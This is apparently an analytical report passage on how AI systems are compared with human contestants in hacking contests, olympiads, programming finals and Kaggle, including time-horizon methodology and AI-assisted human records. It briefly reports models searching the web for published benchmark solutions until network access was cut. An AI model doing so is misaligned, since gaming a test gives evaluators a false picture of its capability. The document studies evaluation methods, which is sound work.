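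The lognormal model gives a rough test of whether first-solve times could explain a tenfold gap. METR's geometric mean is comparable to a median here, since the two are equal for a lognormal distribution. For the fastest time to be a tenth of the median, a contest needs about 65 solvers if the log standard deviation is 1, and more than 300,000 if it is 0.5, far more than any of these contests had. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the fastest time would be a sixth of the median even if all 4,493 Hack The Box teams could solve the challenge, and a third of the median if 50 teams could.

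Both spreads are realistic for hacking challenges, so first-solve times could explain the whole gap or only part of it. Teamwork could explain more of it. If the fastest team has three people on the task and takes a third of the median time, its record in hours is a ninth of the person-hours that a typical team of the same size would need. Time spent on other challenges would offset some of this difference.

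Some parts of the setup also lowered the models' results, while others raised them. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and stopped it after 15 or 25 tool calls, such as running a command, which is very few for a challenge that takes people hours. Some benchmark tasks were impossible to solve as supplied. But many of the challenges had almost certainly been in the models' training data, and he caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

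The small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He thought this was most likely noise, since he had few tasks longer than ten minutes and a handful of lucky solves could change the order. The six-minute figure is therefore imprecise even before any correction to the human times.

Correcting the first-solve times could also change his trend, because the correction would apply only to the contest challenges. The horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models in the study, came from the terminal commands, because he assigned both models a score of zero on every contest challenge. If a correction raised the newest models' horizons tenfold and left the oldest models' unchanged, his doubling time would fall from about five months to about four.

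### Professional estimates and the three-hour horizon

In November 2025 Peters announced a follow-up with Jack Payne. They planned to pay a security expert for time estimates, compare these with first solve times where available, run each model three to five times per task, and add two benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities. The 2026 study by Lyptus Research appears to be the result, since it uses all five of his original benchmarks and the two they planned to add.

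The study's main results, quoted by Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452*, were time horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The study covered 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Calibrated estimates are weaker evidence than timing people on every task, but they are much closer to what is needed to measure a time horizon than the fastest result in a contest. UK AISI also combines measured times with estimates. It timed experts on over a third of its own cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the others, and it says those estimates could be too high or too low.

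The choice of professionals also affects these times. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered participants tasks matched to their skills. A specialist in binary exploitation should finish a binary exploitation task sooner than a security professional picked at random, so the matching probably makes the times somewhat shorter than they would be for the profession as a whole.

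*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, gives a range of human times for each benchmark. The table compares these ranges with those in the July 2025 study.

| Benchmark | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
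| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The new study narrows Cybench's range of task times at both ends. If it kept the challenge that was first solved in two minutes, its estimate for that challenge is at least 19 times as long, which fits many strong teams having raced through an easy problem. If it also kept the 25-hour challenge, its estimate for that one is a quarter of the first-solve time or less. A lone professional is unlikely to be four times as fast as the best of several hundred teams, so unless the new estimate is too low, most of the difference would have to be hours when the winning team was asleep or busy with other things.

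The range may also be narrower because Lyptus left tasks out. According to The Decoder, the study drew on 291 tasks in total, while the original five benchmarks alone supplied 552, so Lyptus must have excluded many. Excluding the easiest and hardest Cybench challenges would narrow the range even if all the times stayed the same. Lyptus has published its data, so a task-by-task comparison should show how much of the change comes from re-timing.

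The times for terminal commands don't fit well with the idea that first-solve times caused the low horizon. Peters timed himself on some of the CyBashBench tasks and estimated the others, without using contest records. But the longest time for that benchmark rose elevenfold, and the longest for NL2Bash more than fourfold. If the tasks are broadly the same, his estimates were low even where contest records could not have biased them.

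InterCode-CTF probably matters most, because its original range included the six-minute horizon. The longest time in its range is now four times the original, and the shortest is 27 times the original. Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators needed 3.5 minutes per task on average, which is less than the shortest time in the new range. The earlier estimates were therefore reasonable for people who knew the material well but too short for the professionals in the Lyptus study.

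### Better models, larger budgets or longer human times

The two studies' horizons differ by a factor of thirty. Newer models account for perhaps a factor of three, though it could be more, since Clark reports that the two newest models lie above the trend line. Longer human times, larger budgets and a different mix of tasks would then explain the remaining factor of about ten.

Token limits can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from two million to ten million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes this as a re-run of the tasks the model had failed. A second attempt at failed tasks can only raise the score, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt instead of the extra tokens. The new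 horizon is also longer than any human time in the summary's ranges, so it is an extrapolation beyond the tasks.

Two million tokens probably allow much more work than 25 tool calls. If moving from the old limit to the new one also multiplied the horizon by about 3.4, longer human times and the change of tasks would together explain only a factor of three. If the old limit made no difference, they would explain a factor of ten. The effect of re-timing could reasonably be anywhere from three to ten, and the change of tasks could push it outside that range.

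Lyptus's newer study found progress at about half the speed Peters found over a similar period. Its doubling time since 2019 is 9.8 months, compared with Peters's figure of about five months for models from 2019 to mid-2025. Lyptus also reports a doubling time of 5.7 months, which is closer to Peters's figure but covers only models released since 2024.

Much of this difference comes from the oldest models. Extrapolating the earlier trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2, released in November 2019, a horizon of well under a second. The Decoder reports a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in the Lyptus study. Longer times for the terminal commands would raise GPT-2's horizon and so flatten the trend, whereas longer times for only the contest challenges would steepen it.

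Researchers could measure the effect of re-timing without any new AI runs. They would fit the horizon curve to one model's successes and failures on the Cybench tasks twice, once with the first-solve times and once with the professional estimates. The model, budget and tasks would be the same in both fits, so any difference between the two horizons would come from the human times. Repeating this for an old model and a new one would also show whether the choice of baseline changes the trend.

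## Hacking contests that AI systems entered

An AI agent in a live contest faces the same new challenges as the human teams, usually with the same time limit. The evaluator gets a rank instead of having to convert a first solve time from a past contest into a task length. That rank depends on who else entered, how the organisers break ties and how long the contest lasts.

Palisade Research and Hack The Box ran two hacking contests for AI systems and humans a week apart in March 2025. For the first, AI vs. Humans, Petrov and Volkov chose cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. They set the difficulty by running one of their agents on older challenges and aiming for a success rate of about 50%. In the contest, that agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges, and four of the other six agents solved 19.

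The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder. It had 62 challenges over six days, and about two thirds required an agent to interact with a remote machine. Two AI teams entered four agents between them. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Petrov and Volkov attribute these low scores to software that wasn't built for remote machines.

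CAI had also been the top agent in the first contest, where one of Palisade's agents, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a contest prompt, finished one place behind it. In Cyber Apocalypse, the two finished 1,637 places apart. An agent's rank therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Developers also put different amounts of work into that software. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their design, while the developer of the agent that came 33rd in the first contest spent 17 hours.

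### Which teams count

An evaluator can express each result as at least two percentages, by dividing by the number of teams that registered or by the number that solved at least one challenge. Two other groups have published both counts. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025, including picoCTF, a large contest aimed at high-school students. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes later entries by Palisade using OpenAI's GPT-5, including one in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, an elite international contest.

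| Contest and AI entrant | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, best agent | 20 | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, best agent | 859 | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, weakest agent | 3,199 | Top 39.4% of 8,129 | Top 80.1% of 3,994 |
| picoCTF, Claude | 297 | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 |
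| ASIS CTF qualifier, GPT-5 | 25 | Top 3.5% of 715 | Top 6.8% of 368 |

The weakest agent in Cyber Apocalypse solved two of the 62 challenges. This put it ahead of 60% of registered teams, but in the bottom fifth of teams that solved at least one challenge.

The best denominator is the number of teams that attempted a challenge. Counting every registered team includes those that never opened a challenge, while counting only teams with a solve leaves out those that tried and failed. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports the number of teams that made an attempt in NeuroGrid, the November 2025 contest between human-only teams and teams working with AI agents. Of 1,337 registered human-only teams, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one. So of the 896 teams that solved nothing, 379 never tried and 517 tried and failed. If the proportions were the same in Cyber Apocalypse,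 the best agent placed in about the top 13% of the teams that made an attempt.

The choice of teams also changes NeuroGrid's headline result. Across all active teams, those with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as those without. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

Part of that difference probably comes from how Hack The Box calculated the 3.2. It took the ratio of AI to human solve rates on each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that hardly any humans solved can have a large effect. Suppose humans solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, while teams with AI solve them 60% and 6% of the time. The average ratio is 3.6, although the teams with AI solve only 1.3 times as many challenges overall.

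### Thirty-two minutes and eight places

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges in the AI vs. Humans contest. The best agent solved 19 and came 20th, the highest place possible with that score. The leaderboard has an agent with 18 solves in 34th place, so 14 entrants had 19 solves and filled places 20 to 33 in order of speed. With one more solve, the best agent could have finished anywhere from first to 20th, and with one fewer it could have come no higher than 33rd.

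Claude was in this group of 14. It started 32 minutes late, which was only about 1% of the contest, but Anthropic calculated that the delay lowered its rank by eight places. In Anthropic's count of 161 teams, that moved Claude from the top 14% to the top 19%. If the contest had been hard enough to spread out the teams' scores, the same delay would probably have lowered Claude's rank much less.

The ranks are not exact, and sources give different numbers of AI teams. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time, and says this would have made it first among the AI teams, but Palisade's leaderboard has other agents in 20th and 21st. Petrov and Volkov count six AI teams with at least one solve, while Anthropic and Hack The Box both count eight.

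Rank also depends on when the contest ends. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was fourth among about 180 teams. It solved two more in the next two days and finished 39th. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS qualifier before finishing 25th. Both models would have looked far stronger relative to people in a shorter contest, because they solved what they could quickly and then stalled while the human teams kept solving challenges.

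Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF, one of the hardest contests, and about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. A contest that separates elite teams from each other can therefore be of very little use for comparing an AI system with everyone else.

Some contests also gave the AI an easier job. Claude came 10th of 28 and sixth of nine in two college contests where teams defend a network against live attackers. In the first, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they did the students, and in the second, Claude didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. The 2026 regional final came closer to equal conditions. Two Anthropic research fellows fielded a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) reports that the team defended the same infrastructure and received the same assignments as every student team.

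### A time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse

One ASIS challenge shows why a contest's winning time makes a poor baseline even when an AI system competes live. Of 368 active teams, 32 solved it, the fastest in 25 minutes from the challenge's release and the median solver in 5 hours 52 minutes. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes, which is 40% longer than the fastest team but a tenth of the median time. The human times include hours teams spent on other work, so the comparison with the median probably overstates GPT-5 Pro's speed. If the human times are lognormal, the 14-fold gap between the median and the fastest of 32 solvers implies a log standard deviation of about 1.3.

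Petrov and Volkov calculated a time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse using median human times, which avoids the bias in using the fastest time. They timed people as Hack The Box does, from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag, so the hours before a participant begins are not counted. The clock still runs while a participant sleeps or works on another challenge.

With these times, they found that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that take people about an hour. They describe this as an hour for a median participant, but the estimate comes from a chart that uses only the top 1% of human teams. That is about 80 teams if they meant 1% of those registered, and about 40 if they meant 1% of those that solved at least one challenge. An ordinary participant would presumably need longer for the same challenges, so the horizon would be longer too.

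The estimate is ten times Peters's six-minute horizon of July 2025. For contest challenges, Peters used first-blood times and estimates based on them. First-blood bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the tasks and agents also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the timing method alone.

### Does it matter which teams count as experts?

The horizon stayed at a similar order of magnitude when Petrov and Volkov varied the percentage of teams they counted as experts. On its face, this is evidence against a large population effect. If weak teams were ten times as slow as strong ones, including them should have made the horizon much longer.

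A team has a completion time only for the challenges it solved. As the evaluator widens the group to include weaker teams, those teams contribute times mainly from easy challenges and unusually quick solves, and the calculation omits their failures.

To illustrate how much this can hide, suppose ordinary teams really need ten times as long as elite teams, the log of their times has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and every team gives up after five hours.

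| | Easy challenge | Hard challenge |
|---|---|---|
| True median, elite teams | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| True median, ordinary teams | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Ordinary teams that finish | 82% | 8% |
| Median among elite finishers | 12 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Median among ordinary finishers | 1.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Apparent gap | 8 times | 2.2 times |

Most of the tenfold gap remains on the easy challenge, but it nearly disappears on the hard one because the few ordinary teams that finish are those that happened to be fast.

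A time horizon depends most on challenges at the edge of the AI's ability. In Cyber Apocalypse, the best agent solved 20 challenges and 858 teams finished above it, so roughly a fifth of active teams probably solved a challenge at that level. In the model, if a fifth of ordinary teams finish, a true tenfold gap looks like a threefold one. Petrov and Volkov could reasonably have called a threefold change a similar order of magnitude, so their test doesn't rule out a large population effect.

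Hack The Box could run a better test because it already records when each participant first opened a challenge. It could include participants who never submitted a flag and treat their completion times as longer than the time they spent. The median for ordinary teams on the hard challenge would then be "more than five hours", which is less precise than 3.5 hours but correct. Some of the teams that submitted no flag might never have finished, however long they had.

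Survivorship bias may also affect NeuroGrid's speed results, which use the median time among teams that solved each challenge. Teams with AI were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams across all solvers and 4.1 times as fast among the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that skilled people gain the most speed from AI. That may be true, but the weaker human-only teams also failed often, and their times include only the challenges they solved, which would make them look faster than they are. The comparison among the top 5% should be less biased, because strong teams leave fewer challenges unsolved.

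### AI assistance in human records

All of these comparisons assume that the human teams worked without AI. That was already doubtful in 2025, when Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of participants in one contest at the HackYeah event used AI.

The longest relevant series comes from Hack The Box's practice machines, servers that players race to break into when the company releases them. *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper by a security professional, covers 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. For each machine, it records how long it took for someone to gain a foothold and for someone to gain full control. Both times fell by about 16% a year. Release date explains only 12% of the variation in log full-control times and 9% in log foothold times, so individual machines vary a lot around the trend.

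The author then compared machines released before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Difficulty | Median first full control, before | Median first full control, after | Change | Machines before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% | 81 and 43 |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% | 96 and 47 |
| Hard | 261 minutes | 191 minutes | −27% | 66 and 32 |
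| Insane | 927 minutes | 303 minutes | −67% | 43 and 15 |

All four drops are statistically significant, and the author takes them as a sign that language models sped up the decline. But times that fall at a steady rate for eight years will also be lower in the later period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart. At a steady 16.5% a year, the paper's figure for full control, times would fall by 54% over that interval. Three of the four drops are smaller than this. The exception is the drop for Insane machines, only 15 of which came out in the later period. To show that the decline sped up, the author would need to fit a trend to each difficulty level and test whether it changed after 2022, and the paper reports no such test.

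The paper also argues that growth in the number of players can't explain the pattern, because it would speed up every difficulty level equally, whereas the falls in record times grow with difficulty. Both claims are wrong. The falls shrink from Easy to Hard before jumping at Insane, and the statistics of the fastest finisher predict that growth matters more where few people are capable. If the log of solve times has a standard deviation of 1, going from 10 to 100 solvers cuts the typical record time by 63%, while going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by about half. More players could therefore help explain why record times fell most on the Insane machines.

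To produce the whole trend, a pool of 100 capable solvers would still have to grow tenfold in about four years, which would lower records by 16.5% a year. Better tools and a growing library of published solutions probably also contributed. The author argues that published solutions should mainly speed up the initial foothold, yet the remaining step to full control sped up more. This is true at three difficulty levels, but on Easy machines the foothold time fell more. Different players are often first to reach each stage, so the gap between the two times often isn't one person's working time.

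So the Hack The Box series shows a long decline that began before language models, and it can't separate their effect from the rest.

### The break in 2026

The evidence from picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs, is much stronger. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of the contest's records in *Skill or Shortcut*. The median first solve time on hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in both 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The share of the field solving a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so speed alone decided their order.

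Having more capable solvers can't plausibly explain an eightfold fall in one year. In the lognormal model with a log standard deviation of 1, that fall would require their number to grow from 100 to about 250,000.

Kearns and colleagues consider three other explanations. They say the challenges were as difficult as before, but this is the organisers' own judgement, with no independent check reported. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solves came immediately and from top teams. An influx of talented newcomers should have raised performance throughout the field, but returning players improved their relative position less often than in earlier years. This last argument is weaker, because returning players can improve and still fall in the ranking if newcomers are stronger. AI assistance remains the most likely main cause, although the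 platform doesn't record which tools people use.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player's account of another contest, supports this reading. It reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the BSides San Francisco contest in 2026, whereas only the winner had come close the year before. The top ten had automated the whole process and solved most challenges within minutes of release. The writer came fifth in 2025 playing alone and estimates that the same performance without AI would have come 75th in 2026. This is one person's guess, but it illustrates how far the same level of human skill can fall in the rankings in a year.

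Hack The Box's annual contest for corporate security teams has a partial record of AI use, because agents can have their own accounts. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published by the company, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026 had an agent account, as did 16 of the next 75 and only 21 of the teams ranked lower. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, so these figures don't show that the agents put them at the top.

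The median solve in the same contest came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. Four fifths of the fall had happened by 2025. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026. Even if those were all among the earliest solves, removing them would move the median only from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the original solves, so the recorded agents can't directly explain most of the twelve-hour fall. Players may have used AI through their own accounts, which would not be recorded. Hack The Box also says that the challenges, the entrants, their preparation and their tools all changed, and that its data can't isolate one cause.

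### What players do with an assistant

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed AI use directly by holding a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 participants, 41 agreed to use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, and the researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 of those 41.

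Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically returned the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The time recorded for such a solve is therefore partly the model's, because the person was copying text between the model and the computer.

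Participants who were experienced with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those who weren't. The inexperienced participants often resubmitted the same request, hoping for a better answer. A leaderboard from such a contest therefore reflects both hacking skill and skill at using AI, and nobody can tell from the submission times how much each contributed.

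Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges without human help. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $95, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Many people on those teams had used models from the same family, so the ranking compares an AI working alone with people using AI. Its rank against unaided people is unknown, but it might well have been first. However, the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the second-place score was the best of 12, so some of the result may be luck.

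### Effects on AI measurements

Undisclosed AI use by human competitors generally makes AI systems look weaker than they are relative to unaided people. It lowers the systems' rank in a live contest. If an evaluator later uses the solve times as task lengths, it also shortens the systems' measured time horizons. For example, if first solve times were five minutes instead of 40, a model with the same successes and failures would have a time horizon one-eighth as long.

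It can also distort the trend. Suppose an evaluator replaces all the tasks in a benchmark every year with new contest challenges of the same difficulty. If the human records fall by 16.5% a year, a true doubling time of seven months would look like 8.3 months. A fall as large as picoCTF's would more than cancel a year of progress at the true seven-month rate, so the AI's horizon would seem to shrink.

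### Getting a purely human record

Evaluators could limit themselves to records from before November 2022, which contain no help from modern chatbots, but current models may have trained on the published solutions. New challenges avoid that problem, but their human times may include AI help. Ordinary online contests can no longer provide both new challenges and unaided human times.

Some organisers have tried to separate teams by AI use. In 2026, KalmarCTF let teams declare low AI use and appear on a separate scoreboard. It offered no prizes for this, so teams had little reason to lie. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) announced two divisions, one called "Old Fashioned", with identical challenges and separate scoreboards. This makes it possible to compare solve times with and without AI, but teams choose their own division, so differences in skill could affect the comparison.

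RITSEC, a student security club's contest, banned AI solving outright. Its challenge lead, sylvie (2026), reports that the organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the entrants were in the top 50 on the global ranking site CTFtime, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. Most of the disqualified teams were caught because they submitted plausible but invented flags, which a model tends to produce when it cannot solve a challenge. Checking for invented flags works best against careless users. The organisers also focused on the top of the leaderboard, and sylvie is confident that wider checks would have caught many more teams.

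Two of the disqualified teams appeared to be run by staff of AI companies, one at Anthropic and the other at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Without the ban, their results would have entered the record as ordinary competitors' times. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards against a repeat.

*The Death of the CTF* proposes a voluntary box that players would tick when submitting a flag to disclose AI use. This would give evaluators some data on who used AI, but it wouldn't verify the answers. Chess sites can check a player's moves for signs of computer assistance, whereas a hacking platform usually records only the flag and the submission time. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), written by a former top player, calls bans almost impossible to enforce in open online contests.

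Supervised contests in one room are more promising, and Kearns and colleagues also favour settings where participants can see each other work. LakeCTF, run at the Swiss university EPFL, held its final on site under a strict AI ban. EPFL reports that 80 participants in 10 teams had eight hours for about 20 challenges. Records from such an event should reflect almost entirely human work, but they come from finalists working in teams of about eight and can't include a solve longer than eight hours. To use them as baselines, an evaluator would also want the organisers to log when each person started and stopped work on each challenge, including unsolved ones.

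## Programming, mathematics and data-science contests

Companies have entered AI systems in school olympiads, university programming finals and invitational coding contests. Researchers have also scored AI systems against old leaderboards from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The results are usually given as a medal, a rank or a rating, each of which compares the AI system with human contestants. The meaning of that comparison depends on who entered and how much work the AI system was allowed to do.

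### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is for school students under 20. Each country sends six, usually the top scorers in its national contests, and they work alone with pen and paper. They get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. About half of the contestants win a medal and about 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

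The IMO limits each country to six contestants, so they aren't simply the best students in the world. Nat McAleese, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), estimates that about 20 American students are good enough for gold, or roughly one in a million of the 17 million Americans in grades 9 to 12. A gold medal is therefore evidence of ability that is very rare among teenagers, but it provides little information about professional mathematicians, who can't enter.

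At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. That was exactly the cutoff for gold, and one point fewer would have earned silver. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher and 45 also scored 35 (Marcus, 2025, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*), so the models tied with the students ranked 27th to 71st. Both "top 4%" and "top 11%" accurately describe this result.

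The gold cutoff also moves with the difficulty of the problems. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 again for 2026. A score of 34 would have earned gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. Google's 2024 system scored 28 and missed gold by one point.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 medals revealed little about AI progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Systems of widely different ability would therefore have scored 35, from those barely able to solve the first five problems to those almost able to solve the sixth.

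AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, each announced a perfect score for its AI. Seven of the 666 students also had full marks, according to GMA News. A perfect score can't show whether the models are slightly or far better than those seven students.

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, wrote that AI had progressed from reasoning through tasks that take top humans about 0.1 minutes to IMO problems that take them about 100 minutes. The contest doesn't record how long each problem takes, but it allows an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the 100-minute figure probably reflects the time limit. The figure also applies only to top humans. An ordinary mathematics graduate might need many hours for the same problem or never solve it.

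### Three students and one computer

The university teams that did best in earlier rounds compete in the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Each team has three students who share one workstation, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025). In 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the top four won gold.

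According to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Google's system solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no university team solved, and would have placed second. OpenAI's system solved all 12, compared with 11 for the best human team.

Finalists' ranks can depend on very small differences. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), the teams in places 7 to 13 all solved nine problems and were ranked by penalty time. Penalty time is the sum of the minutes at which a team solved each problem, plus 20 minutes for every wrong submission on a problem it eventually solved. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came eighth with 1,123 penalty minutes, and the next two teams had 1,128 and 1,133. One more wrong submission on a solved problem would have dropped MIT to tenth.

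Under the same rule, wrong answers don't affect the rank of a system that solves more problems than anyone else. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the system solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The eight wrong answers added 160 penalty minutes, but this couldn't affect the system's rank because no team solved as many problems. The system also learned from the judge's verdicts which answers to discard, feedback that IMO contestants don't get.

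Students also have to share a computer, a limit that didn't apply to the AI systems. A team that attempts every problem has an average of 25 minutes at the keyboard for each one, including testing. The AI systems had the same five-hour limit, but the number of workers and computers was different. Lin and Cheng describe several Gemini agents working on the same problem, each writing its own solution and running code in a terminal. OpenAI had two models generating solutions, and one of them chose which to submit.

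### Ratings from contests that nobody entered

Codeforces is a website that runs online programming contests. Its contestants choose themselves, and many enter regularly for practice. The site gives each of them a rating that works much like a chess rating. If two contestants have ratings A and B, the standard formula for the probability that the first places above the second is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

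A 400-point lead in rating gives ten-to-one odds of winning. In mid-2025 the seventh and tenth highest-rated people on the site were 85 points apart, so the seventh would be expected to beat the tenth 62% of the time.

An evaluator can estimate an AI system's rating without entering it in a live contest, by giving it the problems from a past contest and finding where its score would have placed it. The estimated rating is the one that would make this place the expected result. For example, beating 90% of a field in which everyone is rated 1500 implies a rating of about 1880, while beating 90% of a field rated 1900 implies about 2280. Unlike a rank, a rating therefore adjusts for the strength of the opposition.

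A contest ranking describes only people who enter such contests, and it depends on which of them the evaluator counts. In 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system placed on average in the top 54% of entrants in ten simulated contests. The rating estimated from the same results put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The two figures probably differ because frequent entrants are stronger and make up a larger share of the field in any one contest than of all recent entrants.

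Simulation adds further errors. Codeforces problems are worth fewer points as a contest goes on, so the evaluator has to assume when the AI system would have submitted each answer. Rating estimates also become unstable near the top of the field. If all the human contestants have the same rating, beating 99% of them implies a lead of about 800 points, and beating 99.9% implies 1,200. With 1,000 opponents, those two results are only nine places apart, and a system that beats everyone has no finite rating.

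Lin and Cheng, for example, say that a similar version of Gemini performs as well as the world's top 20 competitive coders. They base this on internal replays of the 2023 and 2024 World Finals. Those finals rank teams of students, and the announcement doesn't explain how Google used team results to compare Gemini with individual coders. The problems had also been public for at least a year, whereas the 2025 problems were new.

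### Kaggle medals and MLE-bench

Kaggle competitors build models that make predictions from a dataset, such as identifying plant diseases from photographs. Anyone can enter, alone or in a team, and competitors often work for weeks or months. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. An agent wins a medal if its score would have won one on the original leaderboard.

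Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. The table applies its rules to four sizes of competition.

| Teams | Bronze or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Top 20 (40%) | Top 5 (10%) |
| 250 | Top 100 (40%) | Top 10 (4%) |
| 1,000 | Top 100 (10%) | Top 12 (1.2%) |
| 5,000 | Top 500 (10%) | Top 20 (0.4%) |

Chan and colleagues say that the thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition. That may be roughly right if large competitions attract more casual entrants. But the percentages are hard to interpret because entrants don't have to prove any skill.

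The best agent in the original study used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of competitions, including an average of seven golds. Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five golds to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, but they add several caveats. An important one is that the agent entered 75 competitions. A person with the same gold rate would need to enter about 53 to win five. The agent beat the median team in only 29.4% of competitions, so its gold count makes it look far stronger than its typical results do.

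*The FM Agent* (2025) goes further and suggests that its agent can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on some complex tasks, based on the medals the agent won. But the leaderboards list Kaggle entrants, who include students and hobbyists as well as some of the world's best specialists. How a typical researcher would score is unknown.

### New test data, old leaderboards

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test data secret after the competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. They compared the agent's score on the new test set with human scores on the original. They checked that sample submissions scored similarly on both, and expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average".

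A single medal is less reliable. On a test set of 2,000 images, the score of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Kaggle scores can be much closer together than that, as when two AI systems tested in 2026 scored 90.10% and 90.21% at identifying cassava leaf diseases. If human scores near a medal threshold are equally close, luck in the choice of test images could easily decide whether an agent gets the medal.

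This luck can help or hurt an agent, so much of it should cancel over 75 competitions. Two other differences consistently make medals harder for agents to win. An agent tested on part of the original training data has less data to learn from than the human competitors had, and selection on noise inflates the human scores near the top of the old leaderboard.

On the other hand, agents have a large advantage because they can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist at the time of the competition. They may also have trained on the winners' published solutions. Chan and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with a competition raised GPT-4o's score, but they say this may not hold for later models. The newer methods and models probably matter more than the other effects in the oldest competitions, and much less in recent ones.

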